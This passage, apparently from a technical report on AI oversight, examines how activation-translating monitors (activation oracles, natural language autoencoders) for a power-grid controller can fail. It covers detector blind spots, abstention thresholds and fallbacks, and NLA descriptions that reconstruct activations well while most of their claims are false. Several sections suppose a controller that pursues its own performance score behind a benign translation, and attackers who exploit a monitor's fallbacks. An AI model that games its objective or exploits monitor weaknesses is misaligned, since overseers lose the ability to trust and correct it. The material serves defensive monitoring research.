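$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If five translators each give lines 7 and 9 a probability of 0.5, the disagreement is zero, because all five make the same ambiguous prediction. If three give line 7 a probability of 1 and two give line 9 a probability of 1, the disagreement is 0.67. The averaged probabilities are similar in the two cases, so confidence alone would hardly separate them. But translators trained on the same data may learn the same wrong default and then agree on it.

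The last method measures *reconstruction error*. An autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, and the error tends to be larger for unfamiliar activations because the network learned to rebuild only familiar ones. An NLA already produces such an error, since it rebuilds each activation from the description. *Random network distillation* is similar. The developer fixes a network $g$ with random weights and trains a second network $f$ to match its outputs on the reference set. The score is $\lVert f(h)-g(h)\rVert$, which tends to be small only for activations like those in the reference set.

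### The length that never reaches the translator

An activation has a direction and a length, and activation oracles receive only the direction. According to Torrielli and colleagues, an oracle adds the policy's activation $h$ to its own activation $r$ in this way:

$$\tilde r = r + s\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $s$ is a fixed strength, normally 1. Dividing by $\lVert h\rVert$ removes the length of $h$. If a fault doubled every number in the controller's activation, the oracle would receive the same input, so its answer and every confidence score computed from it would also stay the same. When the oracle receives activations from several positions, it rescales each one separately, so it can't detect that one position is unusually strong compared with the others.

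NLAs discard the activation's length too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and multiply it by a fixed constant before the verbalizer receives it. The reconstruction error also compares activations of length 1, so it can't reveal an unusual length.

Developers should therefore record $\lVert h\rVert$ before any rescaling and compare it with the usual range for the same layer and position. An unusual length may be a sign of danger, but none of these papers tests that hypothesis. Length might increase when several alarms are active at once and fall when a sensor feed fails. It might also vary for reasons unrelated to the translation, or the policy might make little use of it, because many networks rescale activations between layers.

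For a given policy, the developer can use the test cases with known translations to determine whether length helps detect mistranslations. For each category, the developer computes how well an unusually high or low length separates mistranslations from correct translations, then checks whether adding length improves a score based on direction. If it doesn't, using length will only add false alarms.

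### Why a good density model can be a bad detector

Density models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data than to familiar data, even though they seem like the most principled choice because they estimate directly how likely an activation is. Li, Lu and colleagues credit this finding to several groups, including Nalisnick and colleagues in 2019.

One reason is that the point of highest density may be unlike anything that occurs. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Almost every such activation has a length close to $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. An activation of all zeros has the highest density, yet it practically never occurs. If a failed sensor feed flattened the controller's activations to their average values, a density model would give the result the highest possible normality score.

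Checking an activation's length would catch the all-zero case, but Li, Lu and colleagues point out that choosing length is arbitrary. The average of an activation's 4,096 numbers is also nearly constant across ordinary activations, and the all-zero activation has a typical average. Someone has to decide which property to check, and the right choice depends on the unfamiliar data.

A second reason is that a density model covers only half of the comparison. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an activation is foreign are proportional to

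$$\frac{p(h \mid \text{foreign})}{p(h \mid \text{familiar})}$$

A density model estimates only the denominator, which is the density of familiar data. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single number that averages 0 in familiar data and 2 in foreign data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model whose density falls as the number rises reaches 0.92. In a test on image features, a density model became steadily better at detecting foreign images as the researchers deliberately made it fit ordinary images less well.

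Reconstruction error has a related weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues tested an image generator on photographs of textures, a type of image missing from its training data. After the researchers added noise to the photographs, the generator often rebuilt them accurately, so its error was too low to identify them as unfamiliar.

### When detection cannot be learned

A better method might avoid these failures. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, examines whether any method could succeed in general. It defines detection as learnable if a single method, trained only on familiar examples, comes as close as desired to the best available detector in every situation under consideration as the number of examples grows.

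Fang and colleagues prove that learning to detect foreign data is impossible if it can overlap with familiar data in any way. Even without overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn to detect foreign data across all situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when foreign images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

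Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can vary between situations. Lack of overlap alone is still not enough, but detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates familiar from foreign data, or if the two don't overlap and the density of either one is smooth enough.

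Their method accepts a point as familiar only if no permitted foreign distribution could have produced it. When the minimum distance is $\tau$, this is a nearest-neighbour score with an alarm at $\tau$. Choosing $\tau$ is difficult for the grid's developers because they would need to know how close the activations during an attack can come to ordinary ones, and they have no attacks to measure.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

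Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the usual detectors are built for the wrong task, because a distance score measures whether the network represents an input unusually, while a monitor has to detect whether the input comes from a different source. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two almost coincided, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

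This part of the criticism matters less for a translator. If an attacker's false readings produce ordinary activations in the controller, no familiarity score will detect the attack, but the translator can still accurately report the controller's false belief. The score is meant to find states that the translator may misread, and unusual activations are a better sign of such states than unusual events are.

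An activation contains thousands of numbers, and an emergency may change only a few of them, so normal variation in the rest can hide the difference. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a particular foreign set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign set made detection worse on others. Without examples of an emergency, the grid's developers can't know which directions to keep.

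The common remedies have limits as well:

- *Adding an "unfamiliar" answer.* Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice. Training on simulated storms may likewise help with other storms and do nothing for attacks.
- *Measuring disagreement.* As ordinary training data increase, separately estimated models converge, and they do so on foreign inputs too. In the researchers' experiment with one such method, detection got worse as the familiar data grew.
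- *Using larger models.* Models trained on more varied data detected foreign images better. Even so, the largest still gave some familiar and foreign images indistinguishable features, which cost more than 0.05 of AUROC even for a classifier trained with labels for both.

Some poor results may also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark included a class from the training data in its supposedly foreign set. Correcting the error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementing the argument of Li, Lu and colleagues, because it also found a large gap between detectors that had labelled foreign data and those that didn't. Before the grid's developers blame a familiarity score, they should check that their "unfamiliar" test states are missing from the translator's training data.

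### Failure detectors for robots

Robots provide some evidence on policies that don't use language. Römer and colleagues tested detectors on policies that turn camera images and the robot's own position into movements. Three tasks were simulated (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two were real (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). To cause failures, the researchers changed things like the size of the blocks and the starting position of the rope.

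The FIPER detector combines two signals. It applies random network distillation to the policy's internal representation of its observations. It also samples many possible movements from the policy and uses entropy to measure their spread, because a robot can often complete a task in several distinct and equally good ways. FIPER adds up each signal over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

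Römer and colleagues set the thresholds by *conformal prediction*, using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. In the simplest version, the developer takes the highest score from each of $n$ successful runs, sorts these scores, and sets the threshold to the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$. A new successful run under the same conditions then causes a false alarm with a probability of at most $\delta$. Setting $\delta$ to 1% requires at least 99 runs, because with fewer the rank is larger than $n$. The method does not guarantee that the detector catches any particular share of failures.

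The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the signals and set the thresholds:

| Alarm sounds if | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals are high | One for the whole run | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal is high | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% |
| Either signal is high | One for the whole run | 93% | 57% |

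The best combination of signals scored 78% when averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. Familiarity alone scored 67%, and the spread of movements alone scored 74%. Familiarity was more useful together with another signal because the policies coped with many unfamiliar situations. These figures may be somewhat too high, since the researchers chose the window length and type of threshold by performance on the same five tasks.

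When both signals must be high, the conformal guarantee applies to a single threshold used for the whole run. The researchers averaged results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%, but the detector flagged 13% of successful runs. One likely reason is that the test included successes under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. *SAFECAST* (2026) identifies the same weakness in robot failure detectors generally, because their thresholds are usually set under the original conditions.

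*SAFE* (2025) tested whether detectors work on new tasks. Its policies, which include OpenVLA, build on vision-language models, so they are less like a grid controller. The detectors had access to both successful and failed runs. Each distance and density score below is the difference between a score for successful runs and one for failed runs, whereas SAFE itself is a small network trained to predict failure from the policy's activations. The figures are AUROCs for separating failed runs from successful ones, averaged over the simulated tests:

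| Score | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbours (by direction) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Density model (logpZO) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| SAFE (simplest version) | 0.81 | 0.78 |

On familiar tasks, the trained network was hardly better than simple distances, but its performance dropped much less on new ones. In one simulator, the Mahalanobis distance's score fell from 0.88 to 0.53, close to guessing.

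Both studies predicted whether the robot would fail, not whether a translator would misread it. Still, the grid's developers could adapt SAFE's design by training a small network on the controller's activations to predict the translator's errors in simulated emergencies. They could then test the network on a kind of emergency not used in training.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the grid's developers build a detector far better than any of these. It flags 95% of the 100 critical states and only 1% of the 999,900 ordinary ones. That produces 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

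$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,500 ordinary states. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 32,000 independent ordinary states with no false alarms.

The detector is still useful. An overseer who checked every alarm would review about 1% of all states and find 95 of the 100 critical ones, whereas a random 1% would contain about one. If the detector flags mistranslated critical states as reliably as other critical states, those 95 would include 38 of the translator's 40 critical mistranslations. Whether this is practical depends on how many states the overseer can review.

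AUROC does not reveal the problem, because it does not depend on how rare critical states are. If the scores of critical and ordinary states followed bell curves of equal width, this detector's AUROC would be about 0.998. Under the same assumption, a detector with the AUROC of 0.78 that SAFE reached on new tasks would catch 95% of the critical states only by also flagging about 71% of the ordinary ones, or some 710,000 false alarms.

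Requiring a second detector to agree can reduce false alarms. If the second detector were equally good and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 critical states and 100 ordinary ones would trigger both, and nearly half of the alarms would be real. However, an odd but harmless sensor reading may well trigger both. If the second detector repeated a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 2,000 false alarms would remain, and only about 4% of alarms would be real.

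The 95% figure also holds only if the critical states look unfamiliar. The weekly switching operation is critical but familiar, so a familiarity score is unlikely to flag it. The developers need a separate rule for cases like this, such as always checking before the controller opens certain breakers.

The false-alarm rate can also jump if engineers retrain the controller, because ordinary activations may no longer match the reference set. Raising the threshold would stop the alarms but hide a real problem, because the translator hasn't trained on the new activations either.

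## Deciding when the translator should abstain

A low confidence score or an alarm about an unfamiliar state is useful only if it changes what happens next. The usual response is *abstention*, in which the translator gives no translation and another procedure takes over. The translator's *coverage* is the share of states it translates. Developers have to choose when the translator abstains and what happens to the controller's pending action when it does.

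### Weighing a review against a mistake

Suppose a review by an engineer costs $r$ and an undetected mistranslation costs $L$. If a translation has a probability $p$ of being right, relying on it costs $(1-p)L$ on average, while abstaining costs $r$. Relying on it is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L < r \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 1-\frac{r}{L}$$

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) describes the optimum rule for abstaining in pattern recognition. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a review, the translator should abstain unless its translation has at least a 0.9 chance of being right. If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad, the chance must be at least 0.9999. To confirm that a score means this with 95% confidence, developers would need about 30,000 independent translations with that score and no errors, and few developers could simulate that many emergencies.

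*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability, which makes it easier to apply. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96.

$L$ depends heavily on the action. A small voltage adjustment may do little harm even if the translation is wrong, whereas opening a breaker that feeds a hospital could be disastrous. The monitor receives the controller's internal state and proposed action, so developers can set a separate threshold for each type of action. This works even when nobody has recognised an emergency.

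The rule also assumes that reviews are always right. If engineers misjudge a fraction $e$ of the cases they review, the expected loss from abstaining is $r + eL$, and the threshold falls to $1 - e - r/L$. With an error rate of 5% and $L = 10{,}000r$, the threshold is about 0.95 instead of 0.9999, because review doesn't help when a translation is more likely to be right than the engineers checking it.

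Operators may find it hard to measure an engineer's time and a regional blackout in the same units. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, analyse two alternatives that avoid this comparison. An operator can set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage (the share of cases answered) and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which abstains when the expected loss is above a cut-off, and that they differ from it only in how the cut-off is chosen.

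### Doubtful states and unfamiliar states

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls abstaining on a doubtful case *ambiguity rejection* and abstaining on an unfamiliar one *novelty rejection*. More training data can make an unfamiliar case familiar, but it often can't resolve a doubtful one, because the missing information may not be in the input.

A familiarity score can serve as a filter that runs before the translator. The same filter works with any translator and avoids the computation of translating rejected states, which matters for a slow design such as an NLA. But Hendrickx and colleagues note that a filter that works independently of the predictive model often performs worse, because it can't use information about that model's errors. A confidence score depends on the translator's output, so it can only be applied after translation. A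 monitor can use both scores in sequence, although each adds false alarms.

A translator can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases, so an accuracy figure means little without the coverage, the share of cases answered. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the share of cases rejected. They also point out that the test data must include the kind of case the model is supposed to reject. Without simulated attacks in the test set, the curve doesn't show whether the grid translator abstains during an attack.

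### How one threshold can fail a rare group

A stricter confidence threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that it can make them less accurate for a rare group. They tested classifiers trained on five image and text datasets. As they raised the threshold, average accuracy rose on all five. But on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell for the group on which the classifier was already least accurate. On another task, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

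The classifiers had learned to rely on cues that usually accompany the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It may then be confidently wrong about patients with fluid but no tube, some of whom have not yet been diagnosed. A grid translator that defaults to "routine balancing" has the same weakness.

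Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using the *margin*, which is the confidence in an answer, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. They prove that if a group's margins follow a bell curve or another common type of symmetric curve, a stricter threshold raises the group's accuracy if it started above 50% and lowers it if it started below.

The grid translator's four simulated categories show how large the effect can be. Suppose the margins in each category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the translator abstains whenever its confidence is below 1:

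| Category | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy of remaining answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 99% | 99.95% | 91% |
| Wrong time stamps | 96% | 99.6% | 78% |
| Slow power swings | 90% | 98% | 62% |
| Controller serves its own score | 45% | 41% | 32% |
| Attacker feeds false readings | 9% | 1.5% | 64% |

The threshold raises overall accuracy from 98.996% to about 99.95% and reduces errors during attacks from 91 in every 100 cases to 63. However, nearly all the translations that pass the threshold during attacks are wrong, and an overseer may trust them more because they passed.

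Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss. Accuracy without abstention became similar across groups, and a stricter threshold improved accuracy in every group. The method requires group labels for the training data, so the grid's developers could use it only for categories they had already identified. If the monitor can recognise a category in which the translator is usually wrong, the simplest remedy is to abstain on every case in that category.

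### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which the robot failure detectors used to limit false alarms, can also limit how often the right translation is missing from a set of candidates. For the grid translator it could work as follows:

1. The developers collect 200 states with known correct translations, drawn from the same conditions that the monitor will face.
2. For each state, they sample 20 translations, group them by meaning and compute the share that is correct. The state's score is 1 minus that share.
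3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 95% guarantee, they take the score at rank $\lceil 201 \times 0.95\rceil = 191$. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For each new state, the monitor samples 20 translations and keeps every candidate with a share of at least $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$.
5. If exactly one candidate remains, the monitor reports it. Otherwise, it abstains.

In the earlier example of 20 answers about the faulty line, only "line 9", with a share of 0.6, passes the cut-off of 0.3. A 99% guarantee uses the score at rank 199, which might be 0.8. That would lower the cut-off to 0.2, so "line 7", with a share of 0.25, would also pass and the monitor would abstain.

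The guarantee holds because, if the new state comes from the same conditions as the other 200, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks. The correct translation passes the cut-off if that rank is among the lowest 191, which has a probability of $191/201$, or about 95%. This is true however bad the translator is, because a bad translator produces larger sets of candidates.

However, the 95% guarantee applies to the sets, and the overseer might act only on single answers. Suppose that for half of all states the translator produces several candidates that always include the right one, and for the other half it produces a single candidate that is right 90% of the time. The sets include the right answer exactly 95% of the time, as guaranteed, but one in ten of the translations that reach the overseer is wrong.

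The guarantee is also an average over states. A 99% guarantee allows 10,000 misses in the grid's million states. The method could miss the correct translation in all 100 critical states and still meet the guarantee, since those would be only 1% of the misses allowed.

### When conditions differ from the calibration data

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a guarantee still holds when conditions change. The system translates robot instructions, such as "Never pick up crate 8", into temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and in what order. Its input is text rather than activations, but it must also decide when to abstain.

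The system builds each formula piece by piece. GPT-4o proposes the next piece ten times, and conformal prediction determines which candidates to keep. If more than one remains, the system repeats the procedure with DeepSeek v3 and keeps only the candidates that both models support. If several still remain, a person chooses among them, or halts the translation if none is correct.

The researchers calibrated the system on delivery tasks. They then tested it on more delivery tasks and on new kinds of task, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring unmapped areas:

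| Target success rate | Delivery tasks: success | Delivery tasks: needed a person | New tasks: success | New tasks: needed a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

At the 99% target, the failure rate rose from 0.8% to 15.5% on the new tasks, but the share of tasks in which the system asked a person to choose rose only from 4% to 6%. Some of these failures were noticed, because halted translations count as failures. Sundarsingh and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold when the tasks change in this way. Most errors occurred because the correct piece was missing from one or both models' candidates. A stricter target can't fix such an error if the correct piece never appears among the samples.

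Variants of conformal prediction can extend the guarantee to new conditions, but each needs information that is hard to obtain about an emergency. Weighted conformal prediction reweights the labelled states to match the new conditions. To use it, developers must know or estimate how common each kind of state has become, and the labelled states must include every kind.

*Group-wise* conformal prediction sets a separate cut-off for each category, so that good results on common states can't obscure failures on rare ones. The developers must define the categories in advance, and the monitor must correctly categorise each new state. Each category needs at least 99 labelled cases of its own for a 99% guarantee, and 9,999 for a 99.99% guarantee.

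Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest *robust* conformal prediction for future work. It provides a guarantee for all conditions within a chosen distance of the original ones, so developers must know how far conditions could move. One simple measure of distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. If that distance is $d$, a 99% guarantee falls to $99\% - d$. The hypothetical detector in the previous section flagged 95% of critical states and 1% of ordinary ones, so the distance between critical and ordinary states is at least 94 percentage points. The guarantee for critical states would then be at most 5%. The method suits gradual changes, such as a slow shift in demand, better than emergencies.

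### What happens after an abstention

When the translator abstains, the controller's proposed action is still waiting for a decision. The grid's operators have several ways to handle it, and the times below are only illustrative:

| Fallback | Time needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer examines the raw sensor data | Minutes | An attacker may have falsified those data |
| A second translator or a larger set of samples | Seconds or minutes | It may repeat the first translator's default |
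| A preset safe action, such as cutting a small agreed load | Under a second | It may be wrong for an emergency that its designers did not foresee |
| The controller halts | Under a second | An overload may continue with nothing to correct it |

If there is time, consulting a second model is a good first step because fewer cases then need a human overseer. When Sundarsingh and colleagues removed the second model, the share of delivery tasks that needed a person rose from 0–4% to 30–36.5%. Halting was also an option for them because the robot had not yet started moving. But halting a grid controller during an overload could cause the blackout the monitor is meant to prevent.

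The cost rule can account for this if $F$ replaces $r$, where $F$ is the expected cost of the fallback, including any harm it causes or fails to prevent. The bar is then $1 - F/L$. Suppose a line will fail within 60 seconds unless the controller acts, and the resulting blackout costs $L$. An engineer who needs five minutes is too late, so $F$ is about $L$ and the bar is about zero. Waiting for the engineer is then no better than relying on a very doubtful translation. If the fallback is instead a preset action that would prevent the blackout in 80% of such cases, $F$ is $0.2L$ and the bar is 0.8. The translator is right on only 60% of critical states, so the operators should use the preset action unless they have reason to think a particular translation is more reliable.

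Operators can also combine fallbacks. The preset action can give an engineer time to investigate, as long as someone can reverse it later. If the translator can't distinguish an overload on line 7 from one on line 9, an action that relieves both lines makes the question less urgent. When an attack is possible, engineers need data from a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as a separate set of meters or a call to the substation.

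Attackers who discover which readings make the translator abstain can trigger the preset action whenever they like or flood the engineers with cases to review. The preset action should therefore do little harm even if it is triggered repeatedly.

### Room for 500 reviews

Suppose the grid's engineers can review 500 of the million states. If 95 of those reviews go to critical states, 405 are left for false alarms. The detector can then flag at most

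$$\frac{405}{999{,}900} \approx 0.04\%$$

of the ordinary states. The hypothetical detector flagged 1%, about 25 times too many. If the engineers picked 500 of its 10,094 alarms at random, they would find about five critical states.

Raising the detector's threshold until it produces only 500 alarms works much better. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, the engineers would then find about 74 of the 100 critical states instead of 95. A detector with an AUROC of 0.78, the figure for SAFE on new robot tasks, would find only one or two.

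Engineers also need to rank states by expected loss, $(1-p)L$, not just by the chance of a mistranslation. Of the translator's 10,039 errors, 9,999 are on ordinary states, where little is at stake. If engineers ranked by the chance of error alone, those states could fill all 500 places on the list.

Ties can make the limit hard to apply, since an agreement score based on ten samples can take only a few values. Suppose 300 states score below 0.7 and another 800 score exactly 0.7, with similar amounts at stake. The optimal rule of Franc and colleagues allows a random choice at the cut-off, so the engineers could review the 300 and a random 200 of the 800.

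The cut-off also shows whether 500 reviews are enough. Suppose the last state on the list has a 2% chance of a mistranslation that would cost $10{,}000r$. Reviewing one more state like it would cost $r$ and save about $200r$, so the operator should hire more engineers.

Reviews spread evenly over a year are not much use in an emergency that lasts ten minutes. If 60 alarms arrive in that time and each review takes five minutes, two engineers can handle only four. Grouping alarms from the same event would help, because 30 snapshots of one storm may need only one review. The operators should plan for the busiest ten minutes as well as the yearly total.

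### Vague answers are unmarked abstentions

A vague sentence such as "The controller is responding to unusual load" is no more useful to the overseer than an abstention. If the monitor counts such sentences as answers, it overstates its coverage and doesn't trigger a fallback. In the test by Jakkli and colleagues, nearly half of an activation oracle's answers were generic, so the effect could be large.

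The monitor should treat a vague translation as an abstention. For each type of action, developers can list the details a translation must include, such as the line at risk and the reason for opening the breaker. A language model can then check whether the translation includes them.

The monitor should count vague samples when it measures agreement. Sundarsingh and colleagues discard responses that break their format rules and compute each candidate's share of the valid ones. Suppose 17 of 20 samples were vague and the other 3 were "line 9". If the grid's developers discarded the vague translations in the same way, "line 9" would have 100% agreement. Its share of all 20 samples is 15%, which better reflects how little the translator has extracted from the activations.

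### Prompting and training models to abstain

Another approach is to have the translator itself decide when to abstain. The evidence comes from ordinary language models answering factual questions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a prompt that asked for a confidence score, listed principles such as truthfulness and humility, and announced payoffs: 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". A model that maximised its expected score would answer only if

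$$p - (1-p) > 0.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.7$$

This is the cost rule again. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 0.6 points and a wrong answer loses 2, so the rule gives $1 - 0.6/2 = 0.7$.

Fewer wrong answers may only mean that a model abstains more often. To check for this, Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess after every abstention. They could then count how many errors it had withheld and how many correct answers it had kept. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts:

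| Method | Coverage | Wrong among answers given | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to answer "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

A simple threshold worked slightly better than I-CALM on this model, but across the three models tested, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on average than the best comparable method on a measure that combines the last two columns. Permitting models to answer "I don't know" had unpredictable effects, and it reduced the coverage of Llama 3 8B to 0.2%.

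The announced payoffs did not reliably produce the intended threshold. If GPT-5 mini had answered only when its chance of being right was above 0.7, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but 36% were. A grid operator who needs a threshold of 0.9999 can't rely on a prompt to enforce it.

The same test would work for translators on cases with planted facts. Suppose the grid translator abstains on 150 of the 300 simulated attacks. If it withholds half of its 273 errors and half of its 27 correct translations, its abstentions are no better than random. Developers who train a translator on questions that the activations can't answer also need this test to show that it has learned to recognize those questions.

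*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured each model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain. The models tended to abstain when their earlier confidence had been low, as if they were applying a threshold. The researchers also found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separated high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones. Pushing the activations toward high confidence made the model abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of their analysis.

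These results suggest a possible problem for activation oracles, which work by adding the policy's activation to their own. In the Gemma experiment, the added direction was at most 6% as long as the model's usual activations, whereas an oracle normally adds the policy's activation at full strength. If the policy is a language model with the same internal format, its confidence in its own action might make the oracle less likely to abstain, even when the oracle can't interpret the rest of the activation. Neither the Gemma experiment nor the oracle studies tested this. Developers could add the high-confidence direction to the policy's activations in cases with a planted fact and check whether the oracle abstains less often without becoming more accurate.

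## Checking a translation against other evidence

A translation can pass both the confidence threshold and the familiarity filter and still be false, so the overseer also needs evidence about whether its claims are true. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) test each description by rebuilding the activation from it, but a description can pass that test even if most of its claims are false.

### How an NLA learns

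Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor is a copy of the language model that stops after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a final linear step turns its last activation into an estimate of the original one. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

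$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what the constant guess would give. It doesn't mean that 70% of the claims are true.

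At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because an activation is unlike anything it normally receives in place of a word. The researchers therefore first cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE rose.

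In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer samples descriptions, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its original writing style. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

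Developers of an NLA for the grid controller would need descriptions of sensor readings in place of text summaries.

### Accurate reconstructions from false sentences

No step in this training compares a claim with the facts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tested how much that matters by training two NLAs on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the first NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. Another Claude model judged the claims against the original texts and rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as true and 0.7% of the second's.

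The reconstruction may depend mostly on a few accurate words. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. An NLA that started only from the paragraph about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that reconstruction in a released NLA for the same model depended on as few as about 2% of the specific claims.

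Training does remove text that is useless for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner also added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and it disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence never changed, it could not help to tell one activation from another. A false sentence that changes with the activation can still help with reconstruction, so training may not remove it.

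*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an NLA's reconstructor can detect a single false claim in a description of an activation. The test used 40 conversations and a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor ranked the NLA's own description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed one claim in the description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor ranked the original above the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

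Geometry explains much of this result. The reconstruction already pointed about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so the new error was about

$$\arccos(\cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ) \approx 22.06^\circ$$

The false claim therefore added only 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

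However, Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. Zhang and Turner found few true claims in a similar NLA, so some of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another, which would push the score towards 50%. The experiment also tested only claims about the conversation, which a reader with the transcript could have checked without an NLA.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish clauses in a translation that identify an internal state from clauses that say what it does. In "Load on line 7 is high, and the controller is cutting off district B to protect the grid", the first clause may be enough to rebuild the activation. If the controller is really trying to raise its own performance score, the second clause is false, but the translator is barely penalized for it as long as its wording leads to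 a similar reconstruction. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how often this happens, but overseers often most need to know the purpose of an action.

### Which claims are more often false

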